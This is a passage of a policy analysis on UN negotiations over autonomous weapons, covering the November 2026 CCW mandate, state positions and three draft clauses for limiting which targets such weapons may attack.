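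Just before adoption, the chair clarified a phrase that affects any target limit. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, rather than a class of targets within which the weapon finds and selects objects. This closely matches the distinction in the American directive between choosing a formation and approving a whole class.

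The distinction could leave a gap for fixed infrastructure. If staff select twelve substations from a map and let a weapon choose among them, they might argue that the substations form a specific group, so a limit on autonomous weapons does not apply. The chair remarked that the description depends on what a system can do, which would weaken that argument if the weapon can also search for a class of targets. But the staff might still have checked only the list as a whole, not what losing each substation would do to the city.

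Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal duties and that even provisions using "must" applied only within each state's existing obligations. A military could adopt the report as policy, but it would be unwise to treat the report as proof that states have accepted a new rule on approval.

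### The two-year mandate of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states called for negotiations based on the rolling text in September 2025. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were about half of the convention's 128 parties, well short of consensus.

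Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes and that states needed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. It wanted clear common rules because different national interpretations might undermine the law. This is a danger in a coalition, where one partner might use autonomous weapons only against radars while another uses them against substations in the same city. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

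The review conference reached a compromise in November. The group of experts has two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

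The compromise requires the group to produce an instrument, which goes further than another mandate to exchange views. But a state that opposes a limit to targets that are military by nature can resist it both by keeping the clause out of the text and by insisting that the instrument be voluntary.

In October, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations. This is strong evidence of political support for an instrument, but weaker evidence of support for any particular target clause. Decisions in the CCW still require consensus.

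### Three possible clauses

The new instrument could restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC proposes. It could instead require states to limit target types without specifying which types, as in paragraph 7B of the December draft. Or it could require strike approval for dual-use objects, for example by stating that a person must authorise each attack on an identified object that also serves civilians. The ordinary law would still apply under all three clauses, so none could make an unlawful attack lawful.

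| | By-nature limit | General limit on target types | Strike approval for dual-use objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a commander could approve in advance | Attacks on military radars, tanks, warships and similar objects | Attacks on any type of military objective that the state permits, within its other limits | Attacks on any military objective that does not also serve civilians |
| What a reviewer could check | The target profile before use, and the object struck afterwards | Whether the order set a limit and the weapon stayed within it | A record of who approved the strike, on which object and when |
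| Easiest way to evade it | Claim that a refinery is military by nature | Permit a very broad type, such as "energy facilities" | Classify the object as purely military, or approve it without examining the evidence |

The by-nature limit is the easiest to check before a weapon goes into service. If the weapon uses a library of radar signals, a reviewer can compare each signal with the radar that produces it. Software that has learned to recognise vehicles from pictures has no such list, so the reviewer would have to test what triggers an attack. After a strike on a gas plant, an investigator could easily establish that the plant was not military by nature. The attacker might reply that a human had approved the strike, so the investigator would still need the strike's records.

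With a general limit, the investigator could check whether the weapon hit only what the order permitted, but would have little basis for calling the permitted type of target too broad. Paragraph 7B helps somewhat because it links the limits to whether users can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A commander who permitted attacks on all substations in a region would struggle to show that users could do this. But the dispute would then be about that commander's judgement, and another commander could defend a similar limit on different facts.

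Strike approval leaves a clearer record, but an approver could sign for twelve substations in a minute with very little thought. The clause would therefore have to require evidence about each object's military use and the civilians who depend on it. It should also specify who may approve strikes. Belgium raised a similar problem over changes to a weapon's mission. It warned that somebody working for the manufacturer might authorise them, and wanted the text to require a human who was operating the system.

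Drafters would also have to define "dual-use". Almost any road or fuel depot may serve some civilians, and a clause covering them all would be hard to apply. A list of power, water, transport, communications and broadcasting facilities would be clearer, though it would miss unusual cases such as a warehouse that supplies both shops and drone factories.

The by-nature limit and a dual-use clause requiring strike approval protect different objects. A truck that carries only soldiers today is not dual-use, so a dual-use clause would allow an autonomous attack on it even though it may carry families tomorrow. The by-nature limit would prevent that attack. A military radar that also guides civilian aircraft may be a military objective by nature, so the by-nature limit would let a commander approve an attack on it in advance, whereas a dual-use clause would require somebody to consider the aircraft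 first. An instrument could cover both cases by combining the two clauses.

Any of the clauses could fail if the weapon can change its own instructions. A drone that starts with radars as its permitted targets might add power lines when it finds no radars. Paragraph 7C of the December draft would have required human intervention for significant changes to a weapon's mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep an assurance that only a human could change the targets. Israel proposed to prohibit only changes that would violate the law of war, because a weapon may make lawful adjustments within limits people have set. That is reasonable for a new flight path, but Israel's wording could leave it to the weapon to determine whether a new type of target was lawful, so only a human should be able to change the permitted targets.

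Other states would have limited means of checking compliance. The December draft called for internal investigations and only voluntary exchanges about legal reviews, and it allowed states to withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Türkiye also stated for the record that the September report does not require states to share source code or training data. An instrument could call on states to publish the types of object that their weapons may attack autonomously, without revealing how the software recognises them. If a substation were destroyed, outsiders could then check whether substations were on the published list and, if they were not, ask for evidence that a human had approved the strike.
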